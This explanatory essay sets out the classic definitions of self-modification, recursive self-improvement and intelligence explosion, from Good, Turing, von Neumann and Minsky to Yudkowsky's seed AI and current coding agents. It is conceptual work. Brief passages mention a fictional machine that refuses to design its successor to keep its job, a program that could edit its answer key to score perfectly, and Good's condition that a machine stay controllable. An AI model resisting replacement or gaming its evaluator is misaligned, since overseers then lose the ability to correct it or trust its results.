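# Self-modification, self-improvement, recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion: the classic definitions from Good to Chalmers and Yampolskiy

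## Four things that "self-improving" can mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to improve itself and thereby becomes better at making further improvements. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual task would also be better than humans at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Philosophers and computer scientists have since restated and formalised his argument, and engineers now build systems that carry out parts of this process. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reviewed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" used for quite different ambitions. "Self-improving" can likewise describe a model that rereads its draft and fixes an error or an agent that rewrites its own codebase.

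It helps to pull four meanings apart.

*Self-modification* means that a system changes its own code, parameters or instructions, whether or not it gets better at anything. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves as they spread so that antivirus software cannot match them to a known pattern. Yampolskiy gives this example in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* and notes that the rewriting changes how the code looks but not the underlying algorithm.

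*Self-improvement* means that a system changes itself and does better by some stated measure as a result. For example, a spam filter adjusts the weight it gives to certain words each time a user marks a message as junk, and after a few weeks it sorts more of the mail correctly. The measure must be stated because a filter that catches more junk may also misfile more legitimate mail, so whether it has improved depends on what one counts. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, raises the same difficulty for general-purpose software, where a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. Chen and colleagues also apply the term to a system that improves only its own outputs. The definition above excludes a chatbot that corrects a draft but retains nothing from the correction, because the chatbot itself has not changed.

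*Recursive self-improvement* is self-improvement in which the ability to make further improvements also improves. In Yampolskiy's phrase, the system "gets better at getting better". The spam filter doesn't qualify because it learns about junk mail, but its rule for adjusting the weights never changes. Authors disagree about exactly what would qualify.

*Explosive self-improvement* is recursive self-improvement whose gains continue and carry the system far beyond its starting level, in most accounts quickly. Recursion alone doesn't guarantee this. A system may get better at improving itself in every round and still slow down, because the remaining improvements get harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them. If the system gains 10 points in the first round and half as much in each later round as in the one before, its total gain never passes 20 points.

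Each meaning is a special case of the one before it. The four labels are only a working scheme for comparing authors, and no classic author uses all four. Yampolskiy's three levels of self-improving software come closest, but they don't include a separate level for an explosion. The labels also don't distinguish between authors who imagine a system editing itself and those who imagine it building a successor to replace it, a difference that will matter later.

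### The parts of the loop

A program that reads handwritten postcodes might have one adjustable setting, the darkness at which it treats a mark as ink. It comes with a test of 1,000 scanned envelopes labelled with the correct postcodes. With the setting at 0.50, it reads 900 correctly. A tuning routine inside the program tries 0.55, reruns the test, gets 912 and keeps the change. It then tries 0.60, gets 905, and goes back to 0.55.

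The ink setting is the *target*, the thing that changes. The test of 1,000 envelopes is the *evaluator*, which determines whether a change counts as better. The tuning routine is the *improver*. It proposes a new value, runs the test, compares the scores and writes the better-scoring value into the program. One round of this is a *cycle*. The program has been through two cycles, and one produced a change worth keeping.

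Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write the same loop as an equation:

X^(k+1) = I^(k)( X^(k) ; Φ^(k) )

In this equation, X^(k) is the target at version k, I^(k) is the improver at version k, and Φ^(k) is the feedback available to the improver, in this case the test scores. The current improver uses that feedback to turn the current version of the target into the next one.

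The superscript k on the improver is the most interesting part of the notation, but it makes no difference in the postcode program. The routine always moves the setting by 0.05 and keeps the higher score, so I^(1), I^(2) and all the rest are identical, and the program improves itself without recursion. When the routine can also edit its own step size, the improver becomes part of the target. If it cuts the step to 0.01 and thereby finds that 0.57 scores 918, that is a small example of recursion, because the revised improver has found a gain that the old one would have missed. If it raises the step to 0.5 and finds nothing, it has modified its improver and made it worse.

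The example also shows why Liu and colleagues warn against treating progress in the target as progress in the improver. The score rose from 900 to 912, but the tuning routine did not change. A system can keep producing better versions of itself for a long time while its improver stays the same.

Liu and colleagues count evaluation among the improver's tasks, which is reasonable because something has to run the test. A separate word for the test itself is still useful, because a postcode program allowed to edit the answer key could score 1,000 out of 1,000 by the next cycle without reading any better. Chen and colleagues base their main distinction on this point. They separate improvement against a fixed, external evaluator, which they call bounded self-refinement, from a process that may also rewrite the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no external constraint.

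### Turing, von Neumann and Minsky

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to play his imitation game well. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people might write that much in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He wanted a "more expeditious method", so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind, which he hoped would be simple, and then educating it.

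Turing's proposal has two loops. In the outer loop, a human experimenter does the improving by building a child machine, seeing how well it learns, and then trying another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with changes to the machine as mutations and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He expected it to go faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it. In the inner loop, the machine itself changes as it is taught, partly through rewards and punishments. This is self-improvement in the second sense above, with the teacher as evaluator. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing describes the second sense almost exactly when he writes that a machine that observes the results of its own behaviour can "modify its own programmes so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". He thought this would be possible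 in the near future.

At one point he comes close to the third sense. A reasoning machine must choose which step of logic to take next, and Turing thought these choices distinguish a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. The machine might follow rules for choosing, such as never to use a method when another has proved quicker, and he allowed that it might work out some of these rules itself. A machine that did so would be improving how it thinks and not just what it knows. But he doesn't argue that such gains would lead to further gains. He does ask whether a machine could be like an atomic pile above critical size, in which a single neutron sets off a growing disturbance, but that comparison is about ideas multiplying within one mind, not about changes to the machine's design.

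Turing also asked how a machine's rules can change if they completely describe what it will do, a puzzle that applies to every later definition. He answered that the rules that change in learning are lesser ones, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", while the deeper ones stay fixed. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Any self-modifying program runs on something that it does not modify, and much of the later disagreement is about how much of the improver can be fixed before the process no longer counts as "recursive".

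John von Neumann had already gone further in a lecture he gave in Illinois in December 1949, before Turing's paper was out. Yampolskiy presents him, along with Good and Marvin Minsky, as echoing Turing in 1966, but that is the year the lecture appeared in von Neumann's posthumous *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, edited by Arthur Burks.

Von Neumann's lecture proposes a size threshold for automata to resolve a conflict between two statements that both seem obvious. The first is that complication should fall with each generation, since a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and an automaton that builds another must contain a full description of it plus assembly instructions. The second is that living things descend from far simpler ancestors. Below the threshold, automata can build only automata simpler than themselves. Above it the process, "if properly arranged,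 can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. He thought the threshold probably lay in the millions of parts but said he had no good estimate.

Von Neumann's supporting construction combines a machine A that builds anything from a description, a machine B that copies descriptions, and a controller C that runs the two in turn. Given a description of A + B + C, the combination reproduces itself and gives the offspring its own copy of the description. Given a description of A + B + C + D, where D is any further machine, it produces offspring with a part that the parent lacked. The design of D was already in the description, however, and von Neumann granted that a description of a thing is as complex as the thing. In his sketch, new designs arise only through random changes to the description. A change in D passes to later generations,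 while a change in A, B or C leaves the next generation sterile. Random changes therefore break the machinery of construction, which is the part that recursive improvement would have to make better.

Of the four meanings, von Neumann's comes closest to the explosive one, although the improvement comes through successors rather than self-editing. His sketch has no evaluator to pick out the better offspring. He also acknowledged that none of this could "get out of the realm of vague statement" until somebody had defined complication correctly.

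Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints a passage from a September 1966 article by Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. Minsky wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. The first requirement gives the program a model of what it is improving, and the second gives it an evaluator. The program could then apply its problem-solving power to improving that same power, so each improvement could help it make the next. He judged that the programs of 1966 fell short because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, which is von Neumann's degenerative case. Once programs had a real capacity for self-improvement, he wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will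 begin".

Minsky's account is the closest of the three to recursive self-improvement, and it ends by forecasting an intelligence explosion. That forecast is poorly supported, because he gives reasons why a machine could work on itself but, in the reprinted passage, none for why the results should come rapidly or keep coming.

### One system, several verdicts

These differences determine which terms apply to a present-day system. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduced a coding agent of the same name that edits its own code. An agent analyzes the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature for itself and writes it. The system then tests the altered agent on coding benchmarks and keeps an archive of agents from which later versions descend. The paper argues that this process is recursive because editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding can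 also get better at improving itself. The agents do not edit the procedure that explores the archive.

Whether the Darwin Gödel Machine counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. It meets the one in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), which requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised system in later work and later improvement. *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) also counts it as recursive, because the agent can edit its own self-editing routines. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) sets a harder test, in which the revised process must produce a better next improvement than a frozen copy of the old process would have. Checking this requires an experiment with the frozen improver as the control, since reading the code can't settle it. Under Chen and colleagues'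 distinction, the system is bounded, because fixed benchmarks decide which changes count as better. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which adopts Yampolskiy's levels, finds that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top one.

AI companies present the same problem on a larger scale. Chen and colleagues cite a report that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes recursive improvement as AI helping with its own research and development, which produces better systems that can help more. By that description, a company in Anthropic's position at least looks like the beginning of recursive improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also accepts that people, AI agents and computing infrastructure can form the loop together, but argues that AI doing a growing share of the work does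 not by itself demonstrate a sustained process. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is supposed to be.

Regulators would have to choose one of these definitions. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. A rule based on the loosest definition would cover much ordinary agent engineering. A rule based on the strictest would apply to a system only after someone had run the comparison with a frozen improver, so a developer could avoid the rule by skipping the comparison.

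## Good's ultraintelligent machine

Most of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the paper in which Good made his argument, is about the brain. He thought that engineers would need to know more about human thought before they could build the machine he had in mind, so he spends most of the paper on how a brain might store memories and meanings. The intelligence explosion takes up a few sentences near the start. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and then argues roughly as follows:

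1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design "even better machines".
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is a definition, and few people would dispute step 2. The trouble is all in steps 3 and 4.

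The definition describes only a level of ability. A machine could meet it even if it never changed after its first day, or never designed anything. Good infers from this level of ability that machines would produce better machines, while Minsky, writing a year later, started from that process.

Good's four steps don't require a machine to modify itself. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he raised the ethical question of whether to dismantle one when it becomes obsolete. That question would hardly come up if a single machine kept rewriting itself. In his account, the existing machine is the improver, the design of its successor is the target, and each generation is one cycle. He doesn't say what the evaluator is, or how a machine would find out that its new design was better.

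Later writers often restate Good's argument as one about a machine that modifies itself. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a machine "capable of redesigning itself". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes Good's passage and then calls it a claim about "self-improving machines". "Self-improving" fairly describes Good's succession of machines as a whole, but not any single machine in it.

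Good considers self-improvement once, as a fallback. In a science fiction story he had read, a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". He pictures the machine adding hardware, which isn't self-modification if the term covers only code, parameters and instructions, although the machine would presumably have to change its program to use the new parts. His reply also addresses only a machine that is unwilling to build a better one. A machine that didn't know how to do so might not know which equipment to acquire either.

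### The price and the proviso

In August 1962 B. V. Bowden said on British television that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if anyone could build one, a machine costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent.

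He gives no derivation of the factor of two. It would be about right if intelligence depended mainly on the amount of machinery, and badly wrong if a more intelligent machine needed new ideas that money can't quickly buy. The guess matters because his argument starts only at ultraintelligence. If he was right, anyone who could build a human-level machine would need only a bigger budget to start an explosion. An earlier version from 1962, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of past AI forecasts, makes the gap even smaller. In it, Good imagines a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby and supposes that a "small percentage increase in cost" would turn it into a baby Newton.

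Good writes in his best-known sentence that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher David Chalmers omits this condition when he quotes the passage at the start of his own paper on the subject. The condition applies to the claim about the last invention and not to the explosion, since a disobedient machine could design better machines just as well as a docile one. Good was relying on the machine to tell people how to control it, so if it is not docile, they still need to invent a means of control. He doesn't seem to have taken docility for granted. He suggested valuing the machine at a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

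### Better than what?

Good doesn't specify what the "even better machines" are better than. If he means better than the machines that people design, step 3 follows from the definition. But an explosion needs machines that are better than the one that designed them, and the definition doesn't cover those, because a machine could be better than every human at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself.

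The best reply available to Good is that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, as Chalmers (2010) spells out in *The Singularity*. Suppose machines can be scored and the best machine people can design scores 100. The first ultraintelligent machine then scores at most 100, because people designed it. If it surpasses people at design, its own best design must score more than 100, say 110, which is better than itself.

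This is a good reply, and it also answers the worry that the first machine might already be as good as a machine can be. In that case nothing could surpass its human designers at designing machines, so the machine would not be ultraintelligent. Anyone who thinks that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level should therefore deny that Good's machine can exist, rather than that it could improve on itself. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) comes close to this position. It argues that a machine superior to humans in every domain would also be superior at AI research, and could improve its successors up to whatever theoretical or physical limits there are. But it concedes that the possibility of such improvement is still speculative, and calls this probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion.

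The reply depends on what "surpass" means. One engineer can surpass another by producing equally good designs in a tenth of the time, but a machine that surpassed people only in that way would still stop at 100, just sooner. For this reason, Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, tries to distinguish a mind's speed from what it can eventually learn. He estimates that ten years after human-level AI arrives, the same software on hardware of the same cost would run a thousand times as fast as a human and could read an average book in a second. He admits that it is hard not to consider such a mind more powerful than ours. But its speed doesn't show that it could eventually learn anything a slower copy could not.

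Good also measures his machine against "any man however clever", but no one person would build it. He expected it to need a very large artificial neural network and a multimillion-dollar computer. Until it arrived, he thought, people working closely with machines might achieve the best intellectual feats. A machine could be a better designer than any living engineer but worse than the organisation that built it. If the score of 100 belongs to the organisation, the machine's best design might score only 90. Good could answer that many copies of the machine would also make an organisation. That is plausible, but it adds a premise about how well the copies would work together.

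### One step is not an explosion

Even if the reply succeeds, it establishes only one step. People did not design the machine that scores 110, so the fact that it surpasses people at design shows only that it can produce something above 100. It might go on producing machines that score 105 forever. To get a third machine that beats the second, Good needs a further assumption, which he doesn't state, that a better machine is also a better designer. Even then, the gains could shrink at every step and level off, so Chalmers adds a stronger premise, his proportionality thesis.

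Hall makes the same point about machines that are only our equals. Suppose that people can, given enough time, build an artificial mind as capable as their own. That mind could build another at the same level, and so on without end. Hall observes that there is "no logical implication" that either the people or the AI could improve themselves without bound, since each new mind might be only as capable as the one before it. He uses "universality", by analogy with the universal computer, to mean a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit.

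Hall looks at cases to decide whether any mind has universality, because a definition can't settle the question. Animals learn, but only up to a limit, and chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI. AM and Eurisko, two learning programs by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, appeared to work well at first and then stalled. Failures like these had persuaded many researchers that unbounded self-improvement was a "bootstrap fallacy". Hall nevertheless thinks it is possible, mainly because of science. Individual scientists forget, die and become set in their ways, but the scientific community outlasts them and has so far revised even its most basic ideas. He sees no upper bound on what it can learn.

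He therefore concludes that unlimited feedback would require a community of AIs, each at the level of a research scientist, and that any takeoff would be slower than people might otherwise expect. This considerably changes Good's argument, which requires only one machine.

Science seems weaker evidence than Hall makes it, though. A long record of progress can't show that there is no limit ahead, and the effort it takes has not stayed constant. Thorstad cites an economic review of Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only by putting in far more labour and capital. Good's argument depends on machine design, which in this case became harder as it advanced. That is a reason to doubt his word "unquestionably", though it doesn't refute him, because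 machines that can do research might supply the extra labour themselves.

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) gives an argument that casts doubt on even the first step. He considers idealised agents that only state truths and have infinite time to do so, and ranks them by the ordinals (numbers that continue the count past infinity) they can recognise. A designer that knows its creation's code, and knows that the creation believes only truths, can describe the complete list of ordinals the creation will ever recognise and name one larger than all of them. Such a designer therefore always ranks above its creation. Since no descending sequence of ordinals goes on forever, a chain of such designers must end.

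Alexander takes this as grounds for scepticism about an explosion, not as a disproof. He points out that two machines could get around it by each writing part of a third and keeping their parts secret from each other, so that neither knows the whole code. The more serious limitation is that his ranking credits a designer with everything it could work out in unlimited time, whereas Good's definition is about what a machine can actually do. A programmer can know every line of a chess program and still lose to it, because she can't do the calculations in her head. A designer may also fail to meet Alexander's conditions by testing its creation, as engineers normally do, instead of proving it truthful.

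### Does it have to be "all"?

Good's argument depends on only one intellectual activity, designing machines. A machine that did this better than anyone but could do no other intellectual work would serve for step 3 just as well. Good himself had required less in a 1959 report, which Muehlhauser also quotes. There, the machine need only be "good enough" for people to set it to work on a better one, and an explosion "will clearly occur" at that point. In the 1962 version, people teach the machine "its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Chalmers likewise allows that programming ability might take the place of general intelligence, and that the process could in principle begin below the human level.

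Because his definition covers "all" intellectual activities, Good doesn't have to say which abilities machine design requires. There may be many, and he thought it very possible, for instance, that natural language is an essential ingredient of scientific imagination. The word "all" also supports his conclusion, which is about human intelligence in general. A series of machines, each better at designing chips than the last, might leave people ahead in medicine or law, with plenty left to invent. A machine that was good enough at design could therefore start the process, but the conclusion that it would be the last invention people need to make requires an extra premise, that skill at designing machines brings other skills with it.

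The stronger condition has a practical drawback, because a process of the kind Good described could be well under way before any machine met his definition. It would also be hard to tell when a machine had met it, since nobody can test a machine on every intellectual activity.

Every date Good predicted for the first ultraintelligent machine has passed. In 1962 he guessed 1978, in 1965 he thought it more likely than not before the end of the century, and by 1970 he had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years. The missed dates show that he underestimated how hard it would be to build one. They don't test his claim about what would happen once such a machine existed, because no machine yet surpasses people at everything, though *Humanity in the Age of AI* counts sixty years without an explosion against the whole idea. His 1959 version is easier to test, since AI systems already do some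 of the work of building their successors, and we can ask whether each generation does it better than the last.

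## Yudkowsky's seed AI and the line between weak and strong self-improvement

Good's argument starts with a machine that already designs better than any human, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky starts with one that programs badly and whose human builders still do nearly all the work on it. He called it a seed AI. In a mailing-list message that appears to date from November 1999, he described an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use the new intelligence to keep redesigning itself until it reached the limits of its hardware or became intelligent enough to create nanotechnology.

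A longer document, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, followed in 2001. This report uses the definition from *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002, published in a book in 2007), which describes a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The 1999 wording describes what the machine can do. The 2002 definition depends instead on what its designers built it for, so a machine can be a seed AI before it has improved anything.

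Yudkowsky's definition doesn't require a seed AI to improve itself without human help, and his account of its early development is mostly about human intervention. A later wiki article on the discussion forum LessWrong added that condition, describing a seed AI as one that rewrites its own source code "without human intervention". Yudkowsky's definition relies on the phrase "recursive self-improvement" without explaining it, and to explain it he needed to distinguish between two kinds of process.

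### Improver and content base

Human knowledge has grown faster and faster, while the brains doing the learning have stayed roughly the same. Someone who knows algebra learns calculus more easily, and calculus then makes mechanics easier, but none of this gives the learner a better-designed brain. Yudkowsky calls the brain the *improver* and the accumulated knowledge the *content base*. The process is *weakly self-improving* because positive feedback occurs inside the content base while the improver's intelligence stays roughly constant.

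His other example is human evolution, with natural selection as the improver and the genes of our ancestors as the content base. Each adaptation for intelligence or language opened up new possibilities and tended to increase the selection pressure for further such adaptations. This sped up evolution but did not make the process of natural selection any more intelligent.

In a *strongly self-improving* process, improvements to the content base feed back directly into the improver's intelligence. A seed AI's content base includes its own code, so if it writes itself a better planning routine, it uses that routine to plan its next change. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, a weak process improves X^(k) while I^(k) stays the same, whereas in a strong process improving X^(k) also improves I^(k).

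Knowledge grew roughly exponentially under a constant improver, so we can't identify the kind of process from the shape of its growth curve. We also can't use that growth to predict how fast a seed AI would improve, because culture had a powerful improver from the beginning, while a seed AI would start with a very weak one that gets better. Yudkowsky therefore concluded that a seed AI's progress could be slower than exponential at first and faster than exponential later.

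He also described how the feedback would begin. Suppose programmers write a routine that an AI uses to search its memory, and the AI then rewrites it to run faster. The AI is now a partial cause of one of its own components, a change Yudkowsky calls "self-encapsulation". If the programmers later improve the AI's reasoning, the AI may improve the memory routine again, so one upgrade produces two gains. The second gain won't necessarily lead to a third, and it will probably be small compared with what the programmers achieve directly if the AI has rewritten only a few small components.

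Yudkowsky rejected the objection that an intelligence can't improve itself because the idea is circular. He thought the conclusion didn't follow, and he pointed out that the objection treats intelligence as one indivisible thing. An AI that speeds up its memory search, for example, is working on an ordinary piece of software and doesn't have to solve the problem of "improving itself" as a whole.

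### Four epochs of recursion

AIs with access to their own code can differ in how much they can do with it. Yudkowsky divides a seed AI's development into epochs on four scales: its understanding of its own code, the recursiveness of its self-improvement, its share of the development work, and its overall intelligence. The scale for recursiveness runs from "sparse" through "continuous" to "recursive" self-improvement.

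In the first epoch, the AI has a small set of rigid routines and applies them everywhere until no opportunities remain. Yudkowsky compares this to an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them faster. The compiler might replace every multiplication by eight with a faster operation that gives the same answer, so a second pass would find none left to replace. He doesn't count such changes as self-improvements, because the program's design stays the same.

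Running the compiler on its own source code doesn't help much either, because it produces a faster compiler that makes exactly the same changes as before. Yudkowsky explained this in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

In the second epoch, the program can search for improvements. More computing power sometimes finds extra ones, but the amount needed grows exponentially. A program with ten on/off settings can test all 1,024 combinations to find the best, but twenty settings give over a million combinations, and thirty give over a billion. The program also can't find a new algorithm this way, because it only combines settings that its programmers supplied.

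A system at about this stage can already be recursive in a small way. Yudkowsky imagined a compiler that runs out of time before it can search all the possible optimizations. If it makes itself 20% faster, it can search more of them on its next run. This makes it better at improving itself, but the further gains are small. Under assumptions he admits are unrealistic, the total gain rises to 24%, then to 24.8%, and levels off at 25%.

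By the third epoch, the AI programs well enough that it rarely runs out of things to do. A present-day example would be a coding agent that works through its own codebase, fixing slow database queries and adding missing tests. The engineers usually upgrade the agent before it runs out of such fixes. Only their upgrades make it intelligent enough to notice different kinds of improvement, such as a better way to organise its whole memory. Yudkowsky describes this as opening up new volumes of the "design space", the range of all possible designs.

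The fourth epoch begins when the AI's own changes sometimes do this. In the debate, Yudkowsky supposes that people ask an AI to improve an algorithm for storing, associating and retrieving memories. The AI uses this algorithm too, so it can install the better version in itself. If better recall lets it connect two ideas for the first time, and the connection suggests a new method of planning, the AI's change to itself has opened a part of the design space that it could not see before.

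The boundary between the third and fourth epochs matters most, and Yudkowsky gives no way to measure it. A series of small fixes and a real gain in intelligence may both raise the score on the same test. Extreme cases may be clear, but a developer with a slightly better agent might not be able to tell which epoch it belongs to.

In the early epochs, a lack of understanding largely limits the AI, and Yudkowsky describes several levels of understanding. At the lowest, the AI can rearrange code without affecting the algorithm. At the next, it grasps what code is for, and could tell that two quite different programs both implement a stack, a list from which the newest item always comes off first. At the third, it can connect a simple measure of usefulness, such as how quickly a concept comes to mind, to the algorithm responsible, and so invent and test alternatives. At the highest, it can trace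 intelligence in general down to particular lines of its source code, and add a new process that contributes to the whole. Yudkowsky says of both upper levels that the AI's inventions need not be any better than what they replace.

### Who does the work

The scale for human-driven and AI-driven improvement also has four epochs:

1. A programmer working with the AI does no better than one with an ordinary optimizing compiler.
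2. The AI improves a handful of components that it understands. Its work is useful as a sign of progress but hardly speeds up the project.
3. The AI may do a significant portion of the work, but the creativity of the programmers drives almost all overall progress. Yudkowsky calls this "strongly" programmer-dominated.
4. The AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement, and the programmers are better at it or have more time to think. This is "weakly" programmer-dominated.

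These epochs don't have to coincide with the epochs for recursion. An AI could write most of a project's code without ever making a change that lets it think of new kinds of change.

For that reason, the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to recursion. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, but that developers must check it line by line. Yang, whom the magazine quotes, says people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and he doesn't regard this as genuine recursive self-improvement. This description from the summer of 2026 fits the third epoch on Yudkowsky's scale fairly well, since the AI has taken over much of the work and people supply the direction.

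Other writers use "recursive self-improvement" more broadly. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces the term to Yudkowsky's work of 2001, but applies it to everything from cases in which humans do almost all the work to cases in which AI does most of it. This is convenient for modelling a gradual transition, but it means that a project could count as recursive in an epoch when, on Yudkowsky's account, the AI's contribution barely matters.

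### No cheap way to AI

Yudkowsky wrote that recursive self-improvement follows once a seed AI exists, and is "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He ruled out writing a small program that edits itself and waiting for it to become an AI.

His reason is that a seed AI can help to build itself only to the extent that it is already intelligent. It has no general intelligence until its parts work together as a mind, and that intelligence will be very weak at first. A weak designer can understand only small pieces of a complicated system, so the young AI would have to start with small parts of itself, for which its programmers supply clear measures of success. It could still be useful there because, unlike people, it wouldn't get bored with tiny adjustments. But in these early epochs the programmers would probably dominate the combined work entirely.

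In a mailing-list reply of February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that 80% of the work of building a seed AI would be creating general intelligence, 10% making it self-improving and 10% making it "Friendly", his word for an AI that is safe and benevolent. The first milestones in his *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) don't involve self-improvement. The parts of the AI should first work in isolation, and then work together to produce a single thought. The programmers arrange every step of that thought in advance.

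Yudkowsky did not rule out other routes. Evolution produced general intelligence starting with none, so in theory an unthinking program might do so too. This possibility disturbed him because he saw no way to give such a system human moral concerns. His warning is therefore about what a sensible project should expect, and it doesn't prove that every simple self-editing program must stall.

### The ladder question

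The scales for recursion and for shares of the work both stop early. The scale for shares of the work omits the obvious next stages, in which an AI contributes as much as its programmers and then more. Yudkowsky says he left them out because AI researchers generally treated the subject as taboo. The scale for recursion omits *open-ended self-improvement*, the point beyond which progress can continue without human programmers.

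Whether an AI gets there depends on what Yudkowsky calls the ladder question: after climbing one rung, can it see enough improvements to reach the next? Suppose its ability is 10, and a new batch of improvements becomes visible only at 20. If the improvements it can see now add up to 7, it stops at 17 and needs its programmers to supply the other 3. If they add up to 12, it reaches 22 and sees the new batch. The question then comes up again with different numbers, and reaching one rung doesn't guarantee that the AI can reach the next.

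This is why Yudkowsky thought that effects need not be in proportion to causes. The total effect of an improvement includes its own size plus all the improvements it triggers, and all those that they trigger in turn. He compares this to dominoes, where the number that fall depends on how they are arranged and can't be predicted from the weight of one domino. In the example, an improvement that raises the first total from 9 to 10 could be worth far more than the earlier one that raised it from 8 to 9.

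An AI must also be able to tell which changes are improvements. Yang says in Der Spiegel that the process may halt after the first loop if the AI doesn't know whether what it has developed is any good. The ladder picture assumes that the AI can recognise the improvements it sees, but a system with a poor evaluator might see hundreds of possible changes and be unable to pick out the twelve points' worth it needs to move up.

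Yudkowsky wrote that "we have no idea" where open-ended self-improvement begins, and that nobody knew how fast progress would be after that point. But he gave several reasons for thinking that an AI could reach it.

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, which suggests that the design ability required may not be very high. But evolution had an enormous amount of time, and it didn't have to use its own improved abilities to make each further improvement. Its success shows that good designs exist and that a blind process can find some of them, but it is weaker evidence about how large the gaps between successive improvements would be for a particular machine.

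Another reason is that if people can build an AI and improve it to a roughly human level, an AI at that level should be able to do the same kind of programming. Yudkowsky called denying this "the height of biological chauvinism". He may well be right about the programming, but his argument has the same limit as the reply Chalmers offers on Good's behalf. The programmers have improved the AI up to the human level, and matching their skill doesn't guarantee that the AI can make the next improvement, which might be harder.

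He answers that it would be too great a coincidence if progress stopped at exactly the human level. He argues that being the first species clever enough to study intelligence gives us no reason to think we are near the top. This is a strong argument against a ceiling at our level, but a weaker one against a stall, which requires only one step, at any level of ability, that is too large for the AI to make.

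Yudkowsky also thought that an AI might not need to reach the human level first. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter placing one pixel at a time, because people have no sense that perceives code the way eyes perceive a scene. If programmers gave an AI such a sense, it could surpass them at programming while still inferior in other ways. Today's AI systems write code well, but they learned to do so largely from huge amounts of existing text and code, not through a sense designed for the purpose.

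### Cascades, cycles and insight

By the time of his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had terms for several ways progress can jump, three of which had already happened many times.

In a *cascade*, one development leads to another. Farming produced regular trade, trade produced records of debt, and those records produced writing. Yudkowsky suspected that a similar cascade separated our ancestors from those of chimpanzees, with one mental improvement preparing the way for the next. He argued that progress in a cascade can speed up dramatically even when the pressure driving it stays constant.

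A *cycle* is a cascade in which the output of a process becomes its input, over and over in the same way. His example is the first nuclear reactor, a layered pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. On average, each split in Fermi's pile led to 1.0006 more, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. In an almost identical pile where the number was 0.9994, the reaction would have died away.

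Yudkowsky suggests asking the same question about a self-improving AI: how many further improvements does each improvement trigger, on average? He calls the analogy inexact. Uranium atoms all split in much the same way, but an AI can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. It has to invent a new one each time, so the average could rise or fall over time.

An *insight* is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. Yudkowsky illustrates this with imaginary creatures that evolve the ability to add five to things, and later the ability to add six to odd numbers. They acquire special cases one at a time, while a person who understands addition can handle them all. Insights often lead to other insights, but they don't cycle, in the sense that nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful.

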